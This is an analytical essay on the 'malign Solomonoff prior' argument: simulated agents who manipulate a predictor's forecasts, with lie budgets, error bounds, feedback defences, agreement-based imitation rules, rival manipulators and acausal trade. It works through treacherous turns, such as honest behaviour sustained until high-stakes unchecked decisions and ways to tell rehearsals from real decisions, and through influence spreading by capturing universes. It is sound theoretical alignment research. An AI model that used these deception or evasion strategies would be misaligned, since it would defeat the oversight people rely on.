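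A reader of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked whether the agents really deceive the user, or whether the user should regard itself as living partly in their simulation, which they can continue however they like. Someone answered that this depends on why the user trusts the prior. If the user simply finds it useful for predicting a universe it already believes is its own, a false bit is a treacherous turn. If the user believes that the prior measures how likely it is to find itself in each situation, it is probably in the simulation and will see whatever the agents print next. Kosoy gives her story of the Holy One an alternative ending along these lines, in which the Holy One expects the simulators to make its world depart from its apparent laws. This forecast is right for most copies of the civilisation but wrong for the one outside the simulation, which runs Q.

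### Whether lying makes a program longer

One objection is that the prior already rules out treachery. A program that predicts correctly for N bits and then makes false predictions seems to need everything an honest program needs, plus an instruction to switch at bit N. It must therefore be longer, so the prior should give the honest program more weight.

This is correct for programs that contain the instruction. A program might run the intended model but flip bit N. If N is around a billion, writing it down usually takes about 30 bits, and the command to flip the bit takes a few more, so the program has less than a billionth of the intended model's weight. There is one such program for every N, and the predictor can safely ignore them all.

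Xu replies that the manipulators' programs contain no such instruction. Each program specifies a universe and a rule for reading it, and the lie follows from what the inhabitants want. In the same way, a program that computes the motions of the Earth, the Moon and the Sun determines the date of every eclipse without containing a list of dates. A program that computed the manipulators' universe and corrected their false bit would be longer, because it would have to specify where the correction goes.

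Specifying their goals still takes 5 bits, based on Cohen's guess about how many civilisations would deviate. Specifying the timing takes no more bits if their goals determine it, but choosing at random among a thousand equally attractive decisions would add 10. Honest programs therefore win only if the manipulators' whole description, including their goals, is longer than the intended model, and the objection doesn't show that this must be so.

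### What a lie uses up

Suppose that programs with a fraction f of the total weight print a false bit next and all the others print the true one. The predictor gives the false bit a probability of f. When the user feeds the true bit back, the predictor discards the programs that lied, and a fraction 1 − f of the weight remains. The lie has used up

log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits.

Let T be the total weight of all programs that fit the record, and H the weight of those that will always print the truth. If the manipulators outweigh the intended model by 10 bits and nothing else has any weight, T is 1,025 times H. A lie backed by a fraction f of the total weight multiplies T by 1 − f and leaves H unchanged. Since T can't fall below H, all the lies together can shrink T by at most log₂(T/H) bits, or 10.001 here.

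With lies at 90%, for example, T/H goes from 1,025 to 102.5, then to 10.25 and then to 1.025. After three lies the manipulators have about 2% of the weight left, too little for another lie to have much effect. At other levels of confidence, the same lead gives:

| Probability given to the false bit | Bits used per lie | Number of lies | Total probability given to false bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
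| 90% | 3.3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 65 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 0.0145 | 689 | 6.9 |

To lie more than once, the agents have to divide their weight in advance, because they lose their whole lead at once if every channel they control carries the same lie. To tell three lies that the predictor gives 90% probability each, they let channels with nine tenths of the total weight lie about the first question, while the rest print the truth so that they can lie later. They can arrange this with the lottery or the separate channels they already use to imitate different records.

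The best way for the agents to divide their lead among decisions depends on how the user acts. If the user follows the likelier bit, a lie needs only slightly more than half the weight, so a 10-bit lead is enough to corrupt ten decisions. If the user runs Q with whatever probability the predictor gives it, each further bit used on a lie halves what the agents can still gain from that decision, so they should use more bits on the decisions they value more. If one decision is worth 100 to them and another is worth 1, they do best to push the first forecast to 99.7% and the second to 69%. They would tell the truth about a third decision worth 0.1. The user should therefore expect a perfect record on trivial questions from both manipulators and honest programs.

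### What the error bound leaves open

The limit on the predictor's total surprise also limits its errors. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state the standard result. If a program of K bits determines the true sequence, the probabilities that the predictor gives to false bits add up to at most

K ln 2,

or about 0.69 K. The reason is that if the predictor gives the true bit a probability m, the false bit gets at most 1 − m, which never exceeds −ln m. It also explains why the last column of the table levels off just below 7, since 10 ln 2 is 6.93. When the data involve chance, a similar bound applies on average to the squared difference between the predicted and the true probabilities.

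For a true program of 5,000 bits, the sum is at most 3,466, and a user who always follows the more likely bit makes at most 5,000 mistakes, since each mistake uses up at least one bit. But the bound counts every mistake equally, even one that makes a civilisation run the wrong program. Versions of the result for losses require each loss to lie between 0 and 1, so they also allow several thousand losses of the maximum size.

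Chernov and colleagues note that because the prior covers every computable environment, nobody can make useful statements about how accurate it will be at a particular moment. Such statements are possible for simple statistical problems. For example, after 10,000 tosses of a biased coin, an estimate of the bias is typically within about one percentage point of the true value.

They do prove a bound on the errors that remain after the predictor has seen a record x. For a deterministic environment, the predictor's total future surprise, in bits, is at most

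K(μ | x) + K(ℓ(x)) + a constant,

where K(μ | x) is the number of bits needed to specify the true environment μ for someone who already has x, and K(ℓ(x)) is the number needed to specify the record's length. Their example is a stream that repeats one complicated picture of 512 by 512 pixels forever. The picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the standard bound allows for millions of errors. The new bound allows only a few after the first picture, because that picture already contains all the information there is.

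If all the manipulators lie about the next bit, the surprise when the truth arrives is about as large as their lead, so the same expression limits the lead. Manipulators can be hundreds of bits ahead after a billion bits of sensor data only if specifying the true environment would still take hundreds of bits, even given those data. That may well be the case, because data that both sides reproduce perfectly can't be used to tell which side is right. Even if the data settled everything else, the term for their length could, apart from the constant, be as large as 60 bits, which would be enough for six lies at 99.9%.

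### Whether enough data removes the manipulators

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Xu's post, thinks these guarantees show that something is wrong with the usual argument. Xu conceded that the agents can't predict well in every world, but argued that they can give up accuracy in worlds they don't care about. Wentworth answers that, with enough data, no computable method beats the universal prior in even one computable world. Agents who specialise in the user's world would therefore still eventually lose their influence if they printed anything false there. He concludes that the problem must disappear if the user gives the predictor enough data before asking it for anything, though he adds that nobody can compute how much is enough.

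Wentworth makes an exception for worlds that depend on the predictor's output, since no program can compute them. One of his examples is AIXI, whose actions affect what it observes next. Another is Predict-O-Matic, a predictor in a story about self-fulfilling prophecies. His most extreme example is a world that contains a copy of the predictor, runs it to get the original's forecast, and then produces a different outcome. He infers from these cases that the danger lies in particular environments and not in the prior itself. He expects it to go away once researchers have a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict, which they need for other reasons too.

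*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is more cautious about the same gap. Wyeth thinks a security-minded person should expect that someone could exploit it, even before knowing how.

The argument from data has a weakness even in worlds that do not respond to the predictor. Data remove programs that make errors, but the manipulators can keep their whole lead by predicting accurately until the decision they want to corrupt. To expose them earlier, the user would have to include questions on which the manipulators want to lie. They have no reason to lie about a question whose answer the user already knows.

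According to a reply under the review, apparently by Christiano, manipulation requires that the user get no feedback on some important decisions and that the manipulators be able to recognise those decisions. This lets them limit their lies to those decisions. The writer agrees that the problem would not matter if the user got feedback on every important decision and had time to recover from any catastrophe. But he doesn't see how a theory of predictors within the world would help. Predictors that used reflective oracles instead of the universal prior would seem to have the same problem.

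Wentworth accepted that feedback was closer to the central issue than his own explanation, but in his view the important question is whether the user can tell which answer is right. If it can, it can assemble suitable training data in advance and eliminate the manipulators before relying on the predictor. Catastrophes are then a
 secondary issue. The reply was that the user also has to find the inputs on which the manipulators would deviate. If it can't find them beforehand, it may first encounter one in use, and knowing the right answer afterwards won't undo the damage.

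This last point seems decisive for manipulators who have studied the user's history. They know whether anybody is going to act on a forecast, so rehearsals work only if the manipulators can't tell them from real decisions. Christiano still doubts that any of this will matter much in realistic cases. He thinks the trouble comes from being much weaker than the agents inside one's own prior, and that people should avoid being in that position for other reasons too.

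### Three decisions

The two-program example shows how manipulators could exploit a lack of feedback. Suppose again that they lead by 10 bits, the committee would choose P, and all the manipulators print a 1.

If running Q is irreversible, feedback comes too late. The civilisation sees a forecast of 99.9% for a 1 and runs Q. Since the room is sealed, the committee knows nothing of this and presses 0 a year later. The civilisation feeds this bit back to the predictor, which then discards the manipulators. The committee's behaviour never depended on the forecast, so Wentworth's exception doesn't apply and the guarantee holds as stated. The predictor has made one large error in predicting the sensor record and may never make another. But the guarantee covers only what the sensor records, so it doesn't cover the harm Q does outside the room.

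Slow feedback has a similar effect even when each decision could be reversed. If the civilisation makes a thousand decisions based on the forecast before the year ends, the agents can corrupt all of them with a single loss of 10 bits. The budget therefore limits the number of feedback rounds rather than the number of decisions. The writer who stressed catastrophes worries about a similar case, in which many AI systems encounter the dangerous inputs at about the same time, before anyone has learned from the first failure.

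In a second case, nobody ever checks the prediction. If the civilisation switches off the sensor as soon as it has its answer, the record contains no keystroke to compare with the forecast, and the manipulators keep their whole lead for the next question. Sometimes a check is impossible. For example, if the civilisation asks what the committee would conclude after a million years of thought, it can't wait that long to check the answer.

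Occasional checks help, but they can still let many lies through. If the civilisation checks one answer in a hundred at random, manipulators who lie every time with their full weight can expect to tell about a hundred lies, including the one that exposes them. The choice of what to check must also depend on chance events after the forecast. If the civilisation's earlier history determines that choice, agents who have simulated that history can tell the truth on the questions the civilisation will check and lie on the rest.

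In the third case, the manipulators' lie comes true. Suppose the civilisation passes the forecast into the sealed room, and the committee trusts the predictor enough to press whichever key the forecast rates more likely. The manipulators print a 1, the predictor forecasts a 1, and the committee presses 1. The manipulators' output then matches the record, so they lose nothing by lying.

The manipulators even gain weight, because the intended model can't compute the forecast and needs an extra bit to specify which one the committee hears. Their lead grows from 10 bits to 11, and ten such forecasts in a row would take it to 20. A false bit would have used up their lead, but here they can choose the outcome repeatedly and increase it. A committee that always pressed the key the predictor thought less likely would cause a different failure. The predictor would lose at least one bit each time,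 and its total loss would grow without limit, because no program could print such a record forever.

### Agents who play it straight

So far H has contained only the intended model. It should also include the programs of agents who "play it straight" forever, as Christiano puts it, because those programs also survive every lie.

Honest agents can greatly shrink the manipulators' budget. Suppose that all the agents together lead the intended model by 100 bits, and that the honest ones have one part in 32 of the agents' weight. T/H is then about 32, so the manipulators' budget is only about 5 bits. That allows one lie at 97% or five at 50%, however long the intended model is. After that, honest agents produce nearly all of the forecast, and the user has a reliable predictor, which it would not have if all the agents were manipulators. But this protection depends on the user having already detected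 lies, so it does not help with an irreversible first decision.

A manipulator may also behave honestly for a very long time because a better opportunity keeps coming. Suppose the stakes of the user's largest decision double every year, and each year there is a 90% chance that the user keeps relying on the predictor for another year. Waiting a year then multiplies the expected gain from lying by 1.8, so agents who can lie only once should wait. They should lie when the stakes grow by less than about 11% a year, since 0.9 × 1.11 is roughly 1. A young civilisation whose power is growing quickly may therefore receive good forecasts for centuries. If it takes these forecasts as evidence of honesty and entrusts larger and larger decisions to the predictor, it makes the eventual lie more valuable to the agents.

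### Acting only when the leading models agree

A user could try to make lies useless by refusing to act when the programs with the most weight disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a rule of this kind for a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

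They illustrate the rule with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom quits once the recommendations clearly don't match what they want. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the agent's taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α set to 10^(−14), the imitator asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit.

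In the case of P and Q, the manipulators' model gives the 0 key zero probability, and the intended model gives the 1 key zero probability. If the rule keeps both models, the minimum probability for each key is zero, so the civilisation always asks the committee. The committee presses 0, and the manipulators lose their weight without having influenced anything. As long as the rule keeps the intended model, a lie only causes a delay. This protects even irreversible decisions, because the civilisation learns the truth before it acts.

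The difficulty is keeping the intended model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model is kept with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but give no general way to estimate w. They suggest having the imitator observe the demonstrator for a while first, which quickly raises the true model's weight if many other models make early mistakes. This doesn't help against manipulators, because they make no early mistakes.

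If manipulators lead by n bits, the rule keeps the intended model only if α is below about 2^(−n). With α at one in a billion, it works for leads of up to 30 bits, the same limit Christiano pointed out for Kosoy's confidence threshold. The rule would fail if the lead were close to the 400 bits in Christiano's invented comparison of output channels, but the limit wouldn't matter if the lead were 10 bits, as on some readings of Cohen's estimates.

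A smaller α would extend the range, but programs that reverse a single bit limit how far the user can lower α. In a record of a billion bits, a program that copies the leading explanation and reverses only the next bit is typically 30 to 40 bits longer than that explanation, plus a few bits for the command. If α is small enough to include such programs, then for nearly every bit one of them will predict a different value from the leading explanation, and the user will have to ask each time. The range therefore grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, and no practical amount of data would extend it to hundreds of bits.

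Manipulators could also use the rule to bother the user with needless questions. Kosoy warns that an AI that pauses at every tiny conflict will always pause. With α at one in a billion, agents can force a question by putting slightly more than a billionth of the weight on a false bit, which uses up about 1.4 × 10^(−9) bits of their lead. A 10-bit lead is enough for nearly seven billion interruptions. The agents gain nothing directly from interrupting, but a user who got tired of the questions might raise α and let the intended model drop out.

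Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less and less often over time by bounding the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking at each step. The bound is extremely loose. If all the models in the restaurant example start with equal weight, it is about 2 × 10^50, whereas the imitator asked fewer than 500 times in a typical run. They also prove that an event that would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrator always acted remains unlikely when the imitator takes over, as long as the true model stays among those kept. This result addresses the problem of stakes because it needs no upper limit on how bad the event is. But with the figures from the restaurant example, it gives no protection against events more likely than about one in 10^(10^19).

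These guarantees also assume that the true model is among the candidates from the start. A world that reacts to the predictor could violate this assumption, but the imitator partly avoids this problem because every model receives the imitator's past actions as input and doesn't have to compute them. The rule also needs someone who can answer, so it can't settle what the committee would conclude after a million years. For the choice between P and Q, the answer takes a year, and the civilisation consulted the predictor to avoid that delay.

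## Rival manipulators, shared lotteries and acausal trade

The manipulators discussed so far have all wanted the civilisation to run Q, but other simple universes may contain civilisations that prefer P. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers the objection that their efforts would cancel out. If preferences vary widely, roughly equal numbers of civilisations should push any given decision in each direction. The civilisations can work this out, so they should expect almost no influence and never try.

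Even if the influence did cancel out, the user would not get an accurate forecast. Suppose that one civilisation wants Q, another with equal weight wants P, and each leads the intended model by 10 bits. If both print the answer they want, the predictor gives a 1 a probability of about 50%, although the committee is certain to press 0. The prospect of cancellation also wouldn't necessarily deter everyone, because a civilisation gains more by trying when its rivals are convinced that trying is pointless. If every other civilisation gave up, the one that wanted Q would have 1,000 times the intended model's weight and no opposition, so it could push the forecast to 99.9%.

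### Why the influence might not cancel

Xu first replies that weight falls exponentially with the length of a program, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence on any given reference machine. Two rivals cancel out only if their descriptions are almost the same length. If the description lengths of two universes are picked at random from Xu's range of 80 to 8,000 bits, they have about a 0.25% chance of being within 10 bits of each other. Otherwise, the universe with the shorter description outweighs the other by more than a thousand to one.

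This works for two universes but may not work for many. The number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, and 1,024 universes whose programs are each 10 bits longer than the simplest one's have the same combined weight as the simplest universe. Nobody knows how many universes of each length have interested inhabitants. However, the inhabitants of so many universes would probably disagree. If half of the 1,024 universes have inhabitants who want P and half have inhabitants who want Q, the answer preferred in the simplest universe still gets 75% of the total weight, and a user who follows the likelier answer does what the simplest universe's inhabitants want.

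Xu also replies that civilisations with different values care about different decisions. If each of 100 equally weighty civilisations cares about one decision in a thousand, a civilisation that cares about a particular decision has only a 9% chance of facing any competition over it. But Xu also argues that agents would want influence partly because resources are useful for almost any goal. Decisions that control a lot of resources would then attract nearly every civilisation, so competition should be fiercest where the user has most to lose.

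### A lottery between a hundred rivals

Xu therefore considers the case where 100 universes have equal influence and incompatible preferences. Each could act with 1% probability, which would give it a hundredth of the resources in expectation. If the resources are vast, this may still be worthwhile.

Douglas Hofstadter described a similar lottery in 1983. Each of 20 thinkers can claim a billion dollars by sending a telegram, but only if none of the others sends one. They can't communicate, so Hofstadter concluded that each should roll a 20-sided die and send the telegram only if a particular number comes up. Exactly one thinker sends a telegram about 38% of the time, and otherwise nobody gets the money. Xu's lottery wastes much less, because the forecast reflects the weight of every possible outcome of the draw. If all the rivals act less often, they all lose weight in the same proportion,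 so their shares hardly change until the honest programs catch up.

To work this out as a game, suppose that the user asks the predictor for the whole text of a program and runs each text with the probability the predictor gives it. Each civilisation has its own text, whose success is worth 100 to it, and acting for certain costs it 10. A civilisation that is certain to act has R = 1,000 times the weight of all the honest programs. If it acts with probability r and the other civilisations' probabilities add up to s, the user runs its text with probability

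Rr / (1 + Rr + Rs).

A defector is a civilisation that acts with a different probability from the one the other 99 use. The results are:

| Probability that each civilisation acts | Net gain for each | Best net gain for a lone defector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −9.0 | 0, by staying at home |
| 9.9% | 0.01 | 0.01, by doing the same as the rest |
| 1% | 0.90 | 40.2, by always acting |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 81, by acting 90% of the time |

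Xu's figure of 1% is close to the best the group can do, and 0.1% is slightly better. But the less the others spend, the more a defector can win. Starting from the 1% lottery, a defector gains from a small increase in r whenever the prize is worth more than about 1.01 times the cost of a full attempt, and from acting every time when it is worth more than about twice the cost. The lottery is therefore stable only if a full attempt costs about as much as the prize. With the figures in the table, acting 9.9% of the time is the only policy from which nobody has a reason to defect. The civilisations then spend a total of 99 competing for a prize of 100. Economists call this kind of competition a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980.

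Xu says the civilisations would not defect, for the reasons that motivate functional decision theory. An agent that follows causal decision theory, if it has any reason to try at all, treats the other 99 probabilities as fixed and defects. A civilisation that follows evidential, functional or updateless decision theory also considers how many of the others would decide as it does.

None of these theories recommends keeping to the lottery whatever the rivals are like. If eight others would copy a civilisation's decision, acting every time is a mistake, but the nine of them would still do better by acting 23% of the time, for a net gain of 5.4 each. A civilisation has reason to go above 1% unless at least 90 of the other 99 would follow it. And if just ten civilisations always act, the share of each one that keeps to the lottery falls from 1% to about 0.09%, so taking part leaves it slightly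 worse off. Xu's reply therefore works only if nearly all the rivals reason alike and know that they do.

### What makes an exchange a trade

The rivals could also cooperate through acausal trade, an exchange in which each party acts for the other's benefit because it has predicted that the other will do the same, without any communication. Let X and Y be two civilisations that can each do the other a favour. The favour costs the giver c and is worth v to the receiver. X has a reason to do its part if

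(p₁ − p₀)v > c,

where p₁ is the probability that Y does its part if X does, and p₀ is the probability that Y does it if X doesn't. Y has to make the same calculation about X. If v is ten times c, p₁ has to exceed p₀ by more than 10 percentage points. A high p₁ is not enough by itself. If Y is so generous that it would do the favour anyway, p₀ is just as high, and X gets the benefit without giving anything in return.

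Manipulators who trick the civilisation into running Q are not trading with it, because it doesn't run Q in return for anything. A threat is more like a trade, since both sides respond to what they predict about each other. But a trade leaves you better off than if the other party had never considered you, while a threat leaves you worse off even if you comply. In *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, Kosoy thinks research on metacosmology could be useful in practice, but warns that the knowledge could be dangerous and that people would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from simulators. A commitment to ignore everyone in other universes would achieve this, but it would also rule out beneficial trades.

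Trade is also different from correlation. Two civilisations on similar planets may both build telescopes, but neither does so because of what the other will do. Correlation leads to cooperation only when agents take it into account when they choose. Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality, and Gary Drescher based a theory of ethics on similar reasoning in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. The idea of acausal trade developed around 2010 in discussions of updateless decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies superrationality to civilisations too far apart ever to meet. Oesterheld argues that if we live in a very large universe, it contains many agents who reason as we do but want other things. If we give weight to their values, that is evidence that they give weight to ours.

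Oesterheld's version requires only general knowledge of what such agents tend to want, not a detailed prediction of any particular partner. Others now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* concludes that whoever decides what to do with a universe should consider what other civilisations would prefer, and that we should already care more about what those civilisations want for the universe as a whole.

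A trade has to benefit both sides. Suppose X can decide what happens in one user's universe and Y in another's. If the value X gets from each universe is the square root of its share, it gets 1 from having all of one universe and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 from having half of each. If X values each extra galaxy as much as the last, it gets 1 either way and has no reason to trade unless Y can produce what X wants with fewer resources. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives diminishing returns as the reason humans in possible worlds where they keep control of AI could trade with AIs in worlds where humans lose it. By some human values, the first few planets matter much more than the last few, so humans who have a whole universe could give up a little of it in exchange for the survival of humans elsewhere.

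### Blocs that back one answer

Manipulators have another reason to trade, because when they compete for the same forecast, each one's effort reduces the value of the others'. Suppose X and Y have equal weight and disagree about two decisions. The first is worth 10 to X and 1 to Y, and the second is worth 1 to X and 10 to Y. If they compete over both, each has a 50% chance of winning each decision and expects 5.5, before subtracting the effort of competing. If Y backs X's choice on the first decision and X backs Y's on the second, each gets 10. Legislators make similar deals when they trade votes.

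In Christiano's story, a civilisation that concludes it has a large advantage over the intended model expects its main competitors to be other civilisations like itself. He thinks it reasonably likely that they would bargain early in their history to avoid wasting resources. They would then spend only enough for the group to hold most of the weight. In the hundred-way game, this would be the 0.1% policy, which cuts their combined spending from 99 to 1.

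Early bargains also have the advantage that the parties don't yet know their relative strength. A civilisation that knows it has the shortest program on the most popular reference machine has little reason to pool with weaker ones, just as people who know they will never be ill have little reason to buy health insurance. But a civilisation that hasn't yet worked out its physics doesn't know how much weight it has, and knows even less about its potential partners. The drawback is that it would have to commit to terms it can describe only in outline, and its descendants would have to honour them even after learning that they could do better alone.

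A bloc is more dangerous to the civilisation than a group of rivals. Two equal rivals produce a forecast of 50%, so the civilisation can at least tell that something is wrong, whereas a bloc with the same weight produces a confident forecast. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose acting only when the leading models agree, and rivalry makes this rule safer too. If one leading group prints a 0 and another prints a 1, the civilisation asks the committee, even if the rule has dropped the intended model for having too little weight. Rivals that agree on Q no longer provide this protection.

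### Partners, compliance and the fair split

One objection to acausal trade is that there are too many possible partners. For every imaginable civilisation that would reward X for backing Q, another would reward it for backing P, and X cannot help them all. This is a serious problem for trade in general, but manipulators can narrow down the candidates. Anyone with much influence over a user's forecast lives in a universe with a short program on that user's machine, so X can start with the simplest universes and stop when the remaining ones have negligible weight. X then has to find out what the inhabitants want and how they make decisions, while they try to find out the same about X. Simulating each other in detail could lead to the same regress that arises between agents and users.

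*Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* questions whether we should care about other universes, and agents who don't care have no reason to trade. This objection applies less to manipulators, since most of them already want something in the user's universe.

Compliance is harder to deal with, because neither party can ever check whether the other has done its part or punish it for cheating. If X predicts Y exactly, Y can't profit by appearing cooperative and then cheating, since X would predict the cheating too. But if X knows only what civilisations like Y tend to do, Y can cheat without affecting X's prediction much.

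A commenter on the same post argues that selection removes agents who cannot cooperate. Causal agents fail to cooperate with their own copies, and evidential agents pay a certain kind of blackmailer whom they should ignore, so both kinds lose out. Another commenter adds that successful nations and companies are already somewhat transparent or bound by public rules, and considers this sufficient for acausal trade. But these examples involve partners who can read the rules and stop dealing with anyone who breaks them, so this kind of selection rewards honesty towards neighbours. A civilisation that cheats someone in another universe loses nothing at home, so its success there is little evidence of whether it would keep such a bargain.

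Even agents who trust each other have to agree on how to divide the gains without negotiating. Oesterheld argues that to get the full benefit, all the cooperating agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their goals, with impartially chosen weights. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* infers that there is one optimal compromise morality and that anyone who departs from it gives up some of the gains. On this view, an agent's own values should affect its actions very little, since they are only one sample of all the values in the universe. The agent should consider the whole distribution of values and which of them its resources make it well placed to serve.

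This conclusion is too strong, because there are many efficient compromises. A sum that gives X nine tenths of the weight and a sum that gives each party half can both be efficient, although X and Y would disagree about which to use. In *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023), Johannes Treutlein proves that an efficient outcome requires shared weights, but argues against getting them by putting everyone's goals on a common scale. Treutlein suggests that the parties might instead agree on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal.

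Suppose that X has four times Y's weight, the prize is worth 100 and a full attempt uses resources that each values at 10. If the user runs each program with the probability the predictor gives it, X expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a contest and Y expects 20 − 10 = 10. A deal saves these resources, worth 20 in total, and the Nash solution divides the saving equally, so X ends up with 80 and Y with 20. But if X believes that the user will run whichever program is likelier, it expects 100 − 10 = 90 from a contest and won't accept less in a deal. If Y still expects 10, their expectations add up to the whole prize, so a deal has no gain to divide. X and Y can't discuss their beliefs, so each has to guess what the other believes as well as what it wants.

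### The Hail Mary

Xu attributes to Christiano the idea that if humanity were desperate enough, it could use the universal prior to construct a utility function, a complete statement of goals, and let that function control the entire future. Agents in other universes would care a great deal about this decision, so Xu expects the resulting goals to represent some simulated universe.

Bostrom (2014) discussed an earlier version, in which humanity gives an AI the values of superintelligent AIs that alien civilisations might have built. He presented this as a less ideal but possibly easier alternative to working out what humanity would want after long reflection. Combining the values of many aliens makes it more likely that human values get some weight. FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked, described his paper as a creative use of acausal trade that could help if people weren't confident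 they could control an AI by the time they needed to be.

Xu's reply that civilisations care about different decisions doesn't solve the problem here, because almost everyone with goals for other universes cares who controls one. How the rivals fare depends largely on how humanity turns the prior into a single set of goals. If humanity adopts the most likely utility function, the manipulators in the simplest universe may get everything. If it gives each function a share of the future in proportion to its weight, 100 rivals with equal weight get 1% each without having to make a deal.

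Xu suggests that if arguments about acausal trade and value handshakes are correct, the resulting goals might include some fraction of human values. In a value handshake, agents merge their goals into a compromise instead of fighting. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* objects that the proposal has no obvious connection with acausal trade, because it doesn't favour agents who trade over agents who don't. Someone, apparently Xu, replied in agreement and said the remark about human values was a separate observation.

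The commenter is right that the prior gives a civilisation that never trades as much weight as an equally simple one that does. Trade can affect only what the winners do with their influence, and they will give humans a share only if some humans can offer something in return. The humans who throw the Hail Mary have given up their future, so that offer might have to come from humans elsewhere in the universe, or in another possible world, who kept control of theirs.

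However, even desperate humans have some bargaining power before they use the prior, because they can refuse to use it. If they expect human values to control 1% of the future without it, they should use it only if they think it will give those values more than 1%. Manipulators who foresee this have a reason to include a share of slightly more than 1% for human values in the goals they print. This would be an acausal trade in the strict sense, since each side acts on a prediction of the other. But the more desperate humanity is, the smaller the share it should accept, and if it expects nothing otherwise, any share is an improvement.

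The rivals also have a reason to let others provide the share for humans. If one of 100 equal civilisations includes a 1% share for humans, a weighted mixture of all their goals contains a share of only 0.01%. A bloc could solve this by having all its members include the share. Human values might also get some weight without any trade, because some of the agents who gain influence want things similar to what humans want, or care about what the people they displace want.

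### Universes that help to capture other universes

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* ends with Xu's speculation that influence could compound as agents capture one universe after another. On a single reference machine, this effect is limited. If a captured universe takes 10 more bits to describe than the agents' own, it adds about 0.1% to their weight. They would have to capture 1,024 such universes to double their weight, a gain of only one bit. The total gain is also limited, because the weights of all programs add up to at most one. If the manipulators start with between a millionth and a billionth of the total weight, as Christiano guesses, capturing everything else would gain them 20 to 30 bits.

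The gain could be much larger across different machines. For example, the agents' universe might take 100 bits to describe on machine A and 400 on machine B. If they capture a universe whose people use A but which takes only 120 bits to describe on B, their successors inside it can reach users of B with 2^280 times the weight the original universe has on B. They would still have to compete with the inhabitants of every other universe that is simple on B, so the capture might gain them little more than a chance to compete.

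A captured universe can add weight only if a program computes it. This excludes any universe whose users have a device that gives exact values of the prior, so the influence can spread only through users who approximate the prior or reason about what it contains. Each further capture requires the whole argument to hold again. If it holds in one suitable universe in a thousand, each capture adds about 10 bits to the description of the captured universes. After three captures, the agents' successors need 30 extra bits, not counting the bits needed to describe the universes themselves.
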